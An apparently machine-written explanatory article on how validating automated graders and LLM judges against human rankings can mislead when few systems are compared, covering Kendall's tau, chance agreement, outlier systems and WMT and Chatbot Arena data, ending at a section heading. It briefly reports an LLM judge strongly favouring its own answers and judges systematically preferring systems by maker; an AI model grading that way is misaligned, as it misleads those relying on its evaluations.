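# How few compared systems can make automated graders of AI look trustworthy

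## How a grader is validated by ranking systems

Automated graders score the output of AI systems without a human reader. Developers use them to compare translation programs, summarizers and chatbots, whose output usually has no single correct form to check against. Human readers remain the standard, but researchers have built automatic substitutes because manual annotation is costly and slow, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) note in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. A grader can be a formula, such as one that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a professional translator's version. It can also be a model trained on past human scores, or a classifier that flags unsafe text. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two.

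Automated grading can save a lot of human labour. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) put 1,094 questions about obscure facts to 32 language models. An LLM judge graded all roughly 35,000 answers, while human annotators graded answers from only four of the models.

Graders do not always agree with people, however. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare four AI systems' answers to clinical questions, then gave the same comparisons to three frontier models acting as LLM judges. The judges generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ordered the others differently. On Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27. GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured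 its own answers, averaged −0.20, meaning its rankings leaned slightly against the physicians'.

Researchers validate a grader by having it and a group of people score the same outputs, then measuring how well the two sets of scores agree.

### The data: N systems, M test items

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the data in a form that fits most validations. Each of N systems (the AI models or configurations being compared) produces one output for each of M test items, such as sentences to translate or articles to summarize. This makes N × M outputs. Each output gets two scores, xᵢⱼ from the grader and zᵢⱼ from the human reference, where i is the system and j is the test item.

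The result is a pair of tables, each with N rows and M columns. Gao and colleagues say N typically ranges from a few to dozens and M from tens to thousands, so the tables usually have far more columns than rows.

Researchers compare the two tables at two levels. For system-level agreement they first average each row, which leaves one grader score x̄ᵢ and one human score z̄ᵢ per system, and then correlate the two lists of N averages:

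System-level agreement = τ(x̄, z̄)

For item-level agreement they look at single outputs. A common version takes one test item at a time, correlates the N grader scores on it with the N human scores, and averages the M results:

Item-level agreement = (1/M) × Σⱼ τ(xⱼ, zⱼ)

Other versions pool all N × M outputs into a single correlation, or correlate the scores within each system and average over systems. Translation researchers use the term "segment level", and summarization researchers use "summary level". Here τ is Kendall's tau, but many papers use Spearman's rho, which correlates ranks, or Pearson's r, which correlates the scores themselves.

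### Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems. N systems form P = N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the grader and the humans put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different systems ahead. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / P

Pairwise accuracy, C/P, is the share of pairs that the grader orders the same way the humans do. When there are no ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, so it gives the same information as tau. A grader that orders pairs at random has an expected accuracy of 0.5 and an expected tau of 0.

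Ties need a correction, because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant and a grader that scores from 1 to 5 can produce many of them. The variant tau-b, which Gao and colleagues use throughout, shrinks the denominator accordingly:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

T₁ is the number of pairs that the grader ties and T₂ the number that the humans tie.

A hypothetical study with five systems and three test items shows the whole calculation. The humans score from 0 to 100, and the grader scores from 0 to 10.

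| System | Human scores on items 1, 2, 3 | Human average | Grader scores on items 1, 2, 3 | Grader average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 70, 80 | 80 | 7, 7, 10 | 8 |
| B | 60, 85, 65 | 70 | 8, 5, 5 | 6 |
| C | 75, 50, 55 | 60 | 5, 8, 8 | 7 |
| D | 40, 60, 50 | 50 | 6, 3, 6 | 5 |
| E | 45, 30, 45 | 40 | 3, 2, 7 | 4 |

Five systems form ten pairs. The human averages give the order A, B, C, D, E and the grader's averages give A, C, B, D, E. The orders differ only on B and C, so nine pairs are concordant and one is discordant. Tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and pairwise accuracy is 0.9. If the grader had given B and C the same average, the discordant pair would be a tie instead, and tau-b would be 9/√(9 × 10), or about 0.95.

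The grader agrees with the humans much less on individual items. On the first test item, the humans rank A above B, C above B, C above D and E above D, and the grader reverses all four. That leaves six concordant and four discordant pairs, for a tau of 0.2. Tau is also 0.2 on the second and third items, so item-level agreement is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for whole systems. The grader's errors affect different systems on different items, so most of them cancel in the averages.

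### Good rankings from weak item scores

Real graders show the same gap. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) reports that BLEU, the word-sequence formula that long dominated translation research, correlated above 0.9 with human scores at the system level for translation into English, but below 0.5 on single segments. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study on human rights cases, found that three LLM judges agreed with one another on the ranking of three settings, but on individual cases each judge correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the averaged scores of three human annotators.

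Item-level agreement figures can also make a grader look better than it is if they aren't corrected for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists four strong LLM judges that matched the human choice in about 85% of non-tied comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.5.

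Which level of agreement matters depends on what the grader is for. Wei points out that researchers mostly use graders to choose between model designs or to show that a new system beats an older one, and for those purposes system-level agreement matters. A grader used as a training signal or to filter individual answers has to be right about individual outputs.

### The sample size is the number of systems

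System-level agreement is a correlation across systems, so its sample size is the number of systems, N. Averaging reduces each system's scores on the M test items to one number. If the invented study had used 10,000 test items instead of three, each average would be more precise, but tau would still be computed from five points, however many human judgments the study collected.

Tau also changes in larger steps when fewer systems are compared. Reversing the order of one pair changes it by 4/(N(N − 1)), which is a third with four systems, 0.2 with five and about 0.01 with twenty. The pairs are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. In the example, replacing system C would replace four of the ten pairs.

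### WMT and Chatbot Arena

Much of what researchers know about validating graders comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Teams submit translation systems, annotators score the translations, and other teams submit graders. The organizers then compare the graders' scores with the annotators' scores. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 systems for each. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). For the other two, the score was calculated from the errors, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

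WMT measured system-level agreement by pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, then switched to soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain the grader and the humans are about each pair. In 2025, GPT-4.1, used as a plain LLM judge, had the top score on either measure where reference translations existed, 0.849 on average. Treated as a pairwise accuracy, 0.849 corresponds to a tau of about 0.70, or roughly 29 wrongly ordered pairs out of the 190 that twenty systems form. On single segments, GPT-4.1 ranked 18th, far behind chrF, a simple formula that compares sequences of characters.

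Chatbot Arena gets its human reference from the public. A user types a request, receives answers from two anonymous systems and votes for the better one. Each such contest is called a battle. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) covers nine systems and uses battles from a public release of about 136,000. Because each request reaches only two systems, there is no full N-by-M table, and item-level agreement means that the grader picks the same winner as the voter.

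Analysts commonly turn votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. They give each system a strength s, such that system i beats system j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), and choose the strengths that best explain the votes. The result is one strength per system regardless of the number of votes, so the sample size for the ranking is again N.

A grader can re-judge the Arena's battles, or it can score answers to a separate set of prompts to produce a ranking that is compared with the Arena's. The second approach became common with MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, LLM-judged benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that tau between the Arena and MT-Bench could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were compared.

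### How many systems validations use

Wei recommends comparing at least five systems, because five is the fewest that can show a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% level. Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten, preferably more, and observe that authors typically pick a small set of models arbitrarily.

Older validations in translation and summarization often, but not always, met both standards. In WMT 2017, the language pairs that translate into English had between 4 and 16 systems. The three summarization datasets that Deutsch and colleagues analyze have 16, 25 and 58 systems. Of the six datasets that Gao and colleagues collected, three have 16 systems, and the three for story generation and dialogue have only five or six.

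Papers on language models from 2026 tend to use fewer systems, and they check the grader against different references. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with average human scores in *FindLink*, and warned that the high correlation across systems does not imply agreement on single answers. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), the reference was a single expert who could see the judge's scores while rating, which the paper acknowledges probably inflates the agreement. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) had no human labels for this check in *ARE-bench* and compared LLM judges with one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared its judge with both human experts and a second grader of a different design.

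Researchers also use this design to validate whole benchmarks. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) compared a ranking of models by their forecasts for simulated call centres with a ranking by their forecasts of 33 real organizational changes.

| Validation | Systems | Pairs of systems | Compared with | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 4 | 6 | Human annotators | Identical order |
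| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 6 | Physicians | τ from −0.20 to 0.47 |
| Lin and colleagues | 7 | 21 | Other LLM judges | ρ from 0.93 to 0.96 |
| *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* | 9 | 36 | One expert, not blind | ρ = 0.86 |
| Wei and colleagues | 12 | 66 | Average human scores | ρ = 0.93 |
| Siddiqui and Perera | 12 | 66 | Forecasts of real changes | ρ = 0.92 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 105 | A second grader | τ = 0.89 |
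| Lavie and colleagues | about 20 | about 190 | Human annotators | Pairwise accuracy up to 0.85 |

Most of these figures look reassuring, and some of the studies have other evidence too. The judge that Pan and colleagues used also gave the same grade as the human annotators on 90% to 93% of single answers. The identical ranking adds only six pairs in the right order, because it covered four systems, one of which was the judge itself. The judge was then used to rank 32 systems. A grader that judges quality poorly could also put four or seven systems in the right order. How often does a good result with so few systems mislead?

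## How often a poor grader ranks a few systems well by chance

At the 2017 WMT conference, BLEU ranked the four Czech–English translation systems exactly as the human annotators did, for a tau of 1.000. On the eleven German–English systems its tau was only 0.564. Wei reports both figures along with those for five other language pairs, and the number of discordant pairs follows from each tau:

| Translation into English from | Systems | Pairs of systems | Discordant pairs | τ |
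|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Finnish | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Latvian | 9 | 36 | 3 | 0.833 |
| Russian | 9 | 36 | 4 | 0.778 |
| Turkish | 10 | 45 | 2 | 0.911 |
| German | 11 | 55 | 12 | 0.564 |
| Chinese | 16 | 120 | 14 | 0.767 |

Four systems form only six pairs, and a poor grader can order all six correctly by chance. BLEU's much higher coefficient for Czech than for German therefore may not mean that it is more reliable for Czech.

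### Counting the orderings

Suppose a grader's scores have nothing to do with quality, so that every ordering of the systems is equally likely. N systems have N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, obtained tau's chance distribution by comparing one fixed ranking with all possible rankings. For four systems there are 24:

| Discordant pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
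|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Number of orderings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, and only one matches the human ranking, so a random grader gets the order exactly right 4.2% of the time. *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007) gives the example of two experts who rank four wines and disagree about a single pair. Their tau of 0.67 looks like strong agreement, but a random ordering would do at least as well 17% of the time (4 of the 24 orderings).

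Ten systems have 3,628,800 orderings, too many to list by hand, but the counts can grow one system at a time. Take the four-system counts and add a fifth system that the humans rank last. If the grader also puts it last, it creates no discordant pair. One place higher creates one, and first place creates four. An ordering of five systems with exactly one discordant pair therefore comes either from a four-system ordering that already had one (there are 3) or from the perfect one (there is 1), which makes 4. In general, if T(N, k) is the number of orderings of N systems with k discordant pairs,

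T(N, k) = T(N − 1, k) + T(N − 1, k − 1) + … + T(N − 1, k − N + 1)

where terms with a negative number of pairs count as zero. OEIS's *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the results. For five systems they begin 1, 4, 9, 15, 20, 22.

A tau of 0.8 or more on five systems allows at most one discordant pair. Five of the 120 possible orderings qualify, again 4.2%: the correct ordering and the four that swap one adjacent pair. A random grader would therefore do at least as well as the hypothetical grader that swapped systems B and C about once in 24 attempts.

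BLEU's tau of 0.564 on German–English comes from ranking eleven systems, with 12 of the 55 pairs discordant. A random grader would leave 12 or fewer discordant only about 0.8% of the time. This tau is therefore stronger evidence that BLEU beats random ranking than the perfect tau on Czech–English.

### How widely tau varies by chance

Valz and McLeod give a short derivation of the spread of a random grader's tau around zero in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*. Each system in the human ranking gets a count of the systems ranked above it that the grader has placed below it. For the system in position j, this count can be anything from 0 to j − 1. If the grader's ordering is random, these values are equally likely, and the counts for different systems are independent. The counts add up to the number of discordant pairs, D.

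A count that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to j − 1 has variance (j² − 1)/12. Adding these up for all N systems gives

Var(D) = N(N − 1)(2N + 5)/72

Tau equals 1 − 4D/(N(N − 1)), so its variance is

Var(τ) = 2(2N + 5) / (9N(N − 1))

| Systems | Pairs | Standard deviation of τ by chance | Independent pairs that would give the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.41 | 6 |
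| 9 | 36 | 0.27 | 14 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.19 | 29 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.16 | 38 |

For more than about ten systems, the distribution is close enough to a normal curve that dividing tau by this standard deviation gives a usable test, as Abdi notes. The exact counts are safer for fewer systems. These standard deviations describe a grader with no skill, so researchers have to estimate the margin of error for a real grader's tau from the data.

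Han and Kim compared five LLM judges on nine systems. One judge, GPT-6 Luna, had a tau of 0.167 with the human ranking, and a random grader would do at least as well about 31% of the time. The other four judges scored 0.667 or 0.889, which a random grader would very rarely reach.

The last column of the table shows how much the number of pairs overstates the evidence. Nine systems form 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because a grader that ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. With three systems, independent guesses on the three pairs would all be right 1 time in 8. A random ranking is right 1 time in 6, because two of the eight combinations of guesses are circular and no ranking can produce them. With nine systems, a random ranking is right 1 time in 362,880, while 36 independent guesses would all be right about 1 time in 69 billion.

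Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes a good ranking by chance look much less likely than it is. If the 36 pairs were separate coin flips, tau would have a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 0.27. Jirina (1976), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Kendall's Rank Correlation Statistic*, shows that tau's chance distribution is that of a sum of N − 1 independent variables, or eight for nine systems. These variables are the counts in the derivation above, except the top system's, which is always zero.

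### A mediocre grader

Few graders in use are random. A more realistic worry is a mediocre grader that gets the order of, say, a quarter of pairs wrong on average. Its expected tau is 0.5. How often would its measured tau be much higher by chance?

Answering this takes a model of the grader's mistakes. The Mallows model is one of the simplest. It starts from a central order, here the human ranking, and makes an ordering less likely by a fixed factor φ for each further discordant pair:

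P(an ordering with D discordant pairs) = φᴰ / Z

Z is the sum of φᴰ over all orderings and equals (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)…(1 + φ + … + φᴺ⁻¹). If φ is 0, the grader always reproduces the human ranking. If φ is 1, every ordering is equally likely, as with the random grader.

Take five systems and φ = 0.5, so that each further discordant pair halves an ordering's probability. The average number of discordant pairs is then 2.48 out of 10, or about a quarter. The perfect ordering has weight 1. The four orderings with one discordant pair have a combined weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2, the nine with two have 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and so on. The weights of all 120 orderings add up to

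Z = 1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875 × 1.9375 = 9.54

Tau is 0.8 or more when at most one pair is discordant, so the probability is (1 + 2)/9.54, or about 31%. Nearly a third of the time, a grader that gets a quarter of pairs wrong would appear to get at most a tenth wrong.

For ten systems, φ has to be higher to keep the grader's quality the same. At φ = 0.5, a grader of ten systems would get only 16% of pairs wrong, making it better than the grader of five systems. Raising φ to about 0.653 brings the share of wrong pairs back to a quarter. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn that with a fixed φ the share of discordant pairs shrinks towards zero as the ranking gets longer. They find that a version of the model that fixes the average share instead fits real ranking data better.

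With ten systems, a tau of at least 0.8 allows up to four discordant pairs out of 45. The numbers of orderings with zero to four are 1, 9, 44, 155 and 440. Multiplied by the matching powers of φ, they contribute

1 + 5.9 + 18.8 + 43.2 + 80.0 = 148.8

to a total Z of about 3,342. The probability is about 4%, compared with 31% for five systems.

A good grader is the other half of the comparison, because a high tau is informative only if good graders get it much more often than mediocre ones. The same calculation gives these chances of reaching a tau of at least 0.8:

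| Systems | Random grader | Grader with a quarter of pairs wrong | Grader with a tenth of pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2% | 23% | 56% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 31% | 74% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 15% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% | 55% |

Tau moves in steps, so the percentages do not fall steadily. Four systems cannot reach 0.8 without a perfect ranking, while five can do it with one pair in the wrong order. The ratio between the last two columns is more useful. With four or five systems, the good grader is only about 2.4 times as likely as the mediocre one to reach 0.8, while with ten it is about 12 times as likely. If someone considered the two graders equally likely at first, a perfect ranking of four systems would still leave a chance of about 30% that they had the mediocre one.

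Chance could explain the difference between BLEU's two results. On German–English, 12 of 55 pairs (22%) were discordant. A Mallows grader with that error rate ranks four systems perfectly about 28% of the time. BLEU may have been better on Czech than on German, but a perfect score on four systems is weak evidence that it was.

The model assumes that an ordering's probability depends only on the number of discordant pairs, so swapping the best two systems is as likely as swapping the worst two, even if the best two are nearly equal and the worst two are far apart. Real graders usually find large differences easier to detect. The percentages therefore apply to a simplified grader, and a real one could do better or worse depending on how far apart the systems are.

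The model also treats the human ranking as correct. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) points out that the human scores of a small group of similar systems may not differ significantly, in which case chance can account for a grader's correlation with them. Even an excellent grader would then match the human order only by chance, because that order is itself arbitrary.

Finally, the model doesn't account for a grader that consistently favours a particular system, and rankings of a few systems offer little help in detecting such a bias. Han and Kim simulated each of their judges with the same rate of ties and the same rate of agreement with voters, but with the disagreements placed at random. Every judge's actual tau, from 0.17 to 0.89, fell within the range that covered 95% of its simulations. They conclude that with nine systems the ranking statistic alone cannot distinguish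 random from systematic disagreement. They could show that the judges' preferences were systematic only by breaking the results down by the company that made each system.

### The best of many graders

The calculations so far assume that a team tests one grader once. But a team looking for a grader may try several models, prompts and scoring scales and keep whichever agrees best with the human ranking. Each attempt is another chance to get a good result by luck.

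If k random graders are independent, the chance that none of them ranks four systems perfectly is (23/24)ᵏ. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (23/24)ᵏ

A team that tests 20 worthless graders on four systems has about a 57% chance of finding at least one with a tau of 1. The chance is the same with five systems and a threshold of 0.8, because a single grader's chance is 1 in 24 in both cases. With ten systems and a threshold of 0.8, the team's chance drops to about 0.4%.

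Comparing ten systems gives much less protection against lucky high scores if the 20 graders are mediocre. A grader that gets a quarter of pairs wrong has about a 4% chance of reaching a tau of 0.8, so the chance that at least one of 20 such graders does is about 60%. If one does, its tau would considerably overstate its quality, and the team would probably see a lower value on new systems.

In practice, candidate graders are rarely independent. Twenty prompts for the same model tend to produce the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one matches the human ranking by luck is usually lower than these figures suggest. For the same reason, several graders agreeing with the humans is weaker evidence than it seems.

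In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) tested 29 graders on Indian languages, using the output of three models for each task. Most of the graders, from BLEU to GPT-4.1, had a system-level tau of 1.00 on both translation and summarization, and the researchers took this as a sign that they rank systems reliably.

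A random grader orders three systems perfectly 1 time in 6, so 29 independent random graders would produce about five perfect rankings per task. The study found many more, and its graders as a group are clearly not random. But they all ranked the same three models on each task, and many work in similar ways, such as by comparing the output with a reference text. If one model is easy to recognize as the best and another as the worst, nearly every grader will get the order right. The perfect scores also can't be used to choose between graders, even though LLM judges agreed with people more closely than the older formulas did on single outputs.

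Comparing graders with one another adds more chances for error. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) notes that more than thirty graders form several hundred pairs, and some pairs will show statistically significant differences by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

### Why ruling out chance is not enough

A common significance test for tau starts by assuming that the grader's ranking and the human one are unrelated. Researchers reject that assumption if a random grader would reach the observed tau less than 5% of the time. Abdi lists the smallest tau that passes when only positive agreement counts: 1 for four systems, 0.8 for five, 0.5 for nine and 0.47 for ten.

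A two-sided test is stricter because it also counts reversed rankings. With four systems, even a perfect ranking can't pass at the 5% level, because 2 of the 24 possible orderings (8.3%) are perfect or perfectly reversed. With five systems, a perfect ranking can pass, because the share falls to 2 in 120 (1.7%). This fits Wei's advice to compare at least five systems, although Wei bases that advice on Pearson's correlation.

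Passing the test means only that the grader is probably better than random. With nine systems, a tau of 0.5 means that 9 of the 36 pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the mediocre grader's error rate. The tau needed to pass also falls as the number of systems grows. With sixteen systems it is about 0.3, which a grader can reach with roughly 35% of pairs in the wrong order. Adding systems makes the test better at detecting weak associations, so a pass may reflect only a weak one.

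A more useful comparison is with a grader that is just too poor to use. Suppose a team would reject any grader that gets a quarter of pairs wrong. Under the Mallows model, such a grader ranks five systems perfectly about 10% of the time, so no result on five systems would rule it out at the 5% level. Six systems are enough only if the ranking is perfect, which such a grader achieves about 4% of the time. With ten systems, a tau of 0.8 is enough. The right error rate to test against depends on the decision. A team that uses a grader to discard obviously weak systems can tolerate more mistakes than one choosing between two close competitors.

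An automated grader can rank systems far better than chance and still make serious errors. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examines an LLM judge called UMBRELA, whose ranking of 75 systems had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from human relevance assessments. Leaving out the 15 lowest-ranked systems lowered tau to 0.84, still more than nine standard deviations above what random ranking would give. Yet about 8% of the pairs among the remaining 60 systems, or roughly 140 pairs, were in the wrong order. One system scored 0.81 with the LLM judge and only 0.63 with the human assessors.

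## How the choice of systems changes the measured agreement

Leaving out the weakest systems lowered UMBRELA's tau, although the grader and its scores stayed the same. System-level agreement depends on which systems a study compares as well as on the grader. Systems that differ greatly in quality are easy to rank, so a grader that ranks them well can still rank nearly equal systems badly.

### Why a wide spread of quality raises agreement

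Suppose a grader uses the same 0-to-100 scale as the human annotators, and its average score for each system is the human average plus a random error with a standard deviation σ of 5 points. Adding test items doesn't reduce these errors, because they come from features of a system's style that the grader consistently overrates or underrates.

The grader reverses two systems when the difference between its two errors outweighs the gap in quality. For systems that are g points apart,

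P(correct order) = Φ(g / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 5, the grader orders 61% of pairs correctly at a gap of 2 points, 92% at 10 points and 99.8% at 20 points.

If five systems have human averages of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, as in the earlier hypothetical study, four of the ten pairs are 10 points apart, three are 20 apart, two are 30 apart and one is 40 apart. On average the grader orders 97% of these pairs correctly, so its expected tau is 0.94. If the averages are 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64 instead, the same grader orders only 71% of pairs correctly, and its expected tau is 0.41.

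Pearson's r also depends on the spread. With many systems it is approximately

r = √(V / (V + σ²))

where V is the variance of the human averages. A larger V raises r even if the grader's errors stay the same size.

| Human averages of the five systems | Expected τ | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 20, 58, 60, 62, 64 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

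The last row includes an outlier, a system much worse than all the others. The grader easily tells it apart but still ranks the other four poorly. On those four alone, its expected tau would be 0.35 and its r about 0.41. Adding the outlier raises r to 0.96, higher than for the evenly spread systems.

Tau rises less than r because it ignores how far the outlier is from the other systems. It uses only the order of the systems within each pair, and the outlier is in four of the ten pairs. Among 20 systems, an outlier would be in only 19 of 190 pairs, so using tau instead of r protects much less against outliers when a study compares few systems.

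### Outlier systems in translation

Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in the data from WMT 2019, which covered 18 language pairs, typically with 10 to 15 systems each. Annotators rated translations on a slider from 0 to 100, usually giving 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. At the time, WMT measured system-level agreement by Pearson's r.

To identify outliers, the researchers used a rule based on medians:

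1. Find the median of the human scores and each system's distance from it.
2. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a normal curve.
3. Divide each system's distance by the result, and discard the system if the answer is above 2.5.

An ordinary standard deviation works badly here because the outlier inflates it. In the last row of the table above, the system with 20 points is only 2.0 standard deviations from the mean. That is the maximum possible with five scores, so a cutoff of 2.5 would never remove anything. Under the median rule, the same system is at 13.5.

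The rule uses only human scores. If a system stands out because the grader scores it very differently from the annotators, that is a grading error, and discarding the system would hide it.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained outliers. The table shows Pearson's r with and without them for BLEU, YiSi-1 and YiSi-2. YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with that of a reference translation, and YiSi-2 compares it with that of the source text.

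| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

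Two outlier systems accounted for all of YiSi-2's 0.92 correlation with human scores on English–German. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no linear relationship with the human ones. Kendall's tau would have been less misleading, because a grader that places both outliers correctly and orders the other 20 at random has an expected tau of only about 0.18.

The outliers also hid differences between graders. The researchers repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English–German systems at random. Whenever the draw included the most extreme outlier, BLEU, YiSi-1 and the trained grader ESIM all correlated above 0.97 with the human scores. When it included neither outlier, YiSi-1 and ESIM usually correlated with them much more strongly than BLEU did.

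Removing outliers doesn't always lower agreement. Most graders overrated the weak outlier in Gujarati–English, and their correlations rose without it. A developer would want to know about such a mistake, so Mathur and colleagues think reporting only the correlation without outliers is inadequate.

### Are strong systems harder to grade, or only similar ones?

The organizers of WMT 2019 sorted the systems by human score and computed correlations for only the top N. For seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as N shrank, and with four systems it was close to zero or negative. This suggested that graders fail on the best systems, although a smaller set also gives a less stable correlation and often contains systems that are closer in quality.

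Mathur and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the number of systems constant. They moved a window of four systems up the ranking, from the worst to the best. On German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. The two windows share three systems, so replacing one system reversed the correlation. ESIM's correlation moved in the opposite direction.

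With windows of eight systems, the correlations were steadier and showed no consistent trend with quality. Other evidence also suggested that the systems' strength was not the cause. When only the top N systems were compared, agreement rose as N shrank for English–Chinese, where the top systems were close to human quality, but fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best were far from it.

The researchers attribute the low correlations partly to noise from small samples rather than to real flaws in the graders. They also consider 10 to 15 systems too few to show whether graders become less reliable as quality rises. Low agreement on the top four systems therefore does not prove that graders fail on strong systems.

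*Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) compared summarization graders with one another instead of with people, and found that their agreement depended on how wide the range of scores was and hardly at all on whether the scores were high or low. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) attributes variable results on WMT data partly to the same effect. English–Czech systems are consistently good and therefore hard to rank, while the quality of output for Icelandic, Zulu and Hausa varies more.

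### Pairs with realistically small differences

The systems that developers compare are often nearly equal, but validations usually include many pairs that are much further apart.

Mathur and colleagues examined 1,362 pairs of translation systems across all the language pairs. More than half of the system pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points did not differ significantly in human scores. Even with a difference of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the system pairs were of similar quality. Papers commonly reported BLEU gains of 1 to 2 points.

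Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, restricted the measure of agreement to such small differences. They surveyed 23 papers on news summarization and found that the average improvement was 0.49 points on ROUGE-1, an automated grading formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. They then computed tau using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores were less than 0.5 points apart.

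| Dataset | Systems | ROUGE-1's τ, all pairs | ROUGE-1's τ, pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 did little or no better than chance on score differences of the size that researchers usually report. Most of its overall agreement came from pairs of systems with widely separated scores. In REALSumm, for example, the systems form groups with low, medium and high ROUGE scores, about 5 points apart. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts, did better, but its tau on SummEval fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

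These estimates are uncertain. The closest fifth of the SummEval pairs contains only 24 pairs, and a tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Deutsch and colleagues note that there may also be too few human judgments to tell similar systems apart. They present the figures as the best available estimates, not as proof that the graders fail. They also expect steady gains in ROUGE over several years to reflect real progress, even if many of the individual gains do not.

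The choice of test items can also change how far apart the systems are. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), which introduced REALSumm, guided its sampling of articles by the average and spread of the systems' scores on each one, calculated with graders such as ROUGE. Sampling by score can ensure that the test set includes both articles on which the systems differ greatly and articles on which they hardly differ, whereas a purely random sample would contain mostly the most common kind of article.

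The choice of systems might affect agreement, but the difference between 0.73 on REALSumm and 0.45 on SummEval can't show by how much, because the two datasets differ in both their systems and their kinds of human scores. ROUGE-1's near-zero tau on close pairs in both datasets is easier to interpret, because the gap between the paired systems is the same size in each.

Pooling two groups of different quality can have a similar effect on scores for single outputs. *SQuALITY* (2022), a paper on a dataset of long-document summaries, reports that graders correlated well with human judgments when it combined summaries by people and by models, but only weakly within either group. A grader can produce this pattern if it can tell the two groups apart, even if it can't rank the summaries within either one.

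### Ranking similar language models

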